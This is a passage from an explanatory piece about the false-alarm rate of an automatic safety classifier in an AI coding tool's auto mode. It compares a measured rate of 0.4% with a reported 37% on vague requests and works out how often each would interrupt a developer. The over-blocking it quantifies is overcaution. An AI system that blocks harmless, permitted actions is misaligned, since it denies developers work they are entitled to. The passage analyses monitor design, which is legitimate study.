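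Auto mode avoids most of this because it prompts the developer only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on its employees' work. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false alarms. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 37% on vague requests. If each block were independent of the last, that rate would produce three false alarms in a row after about 30 harmless actions on average, and the developer would be answering prompts again.
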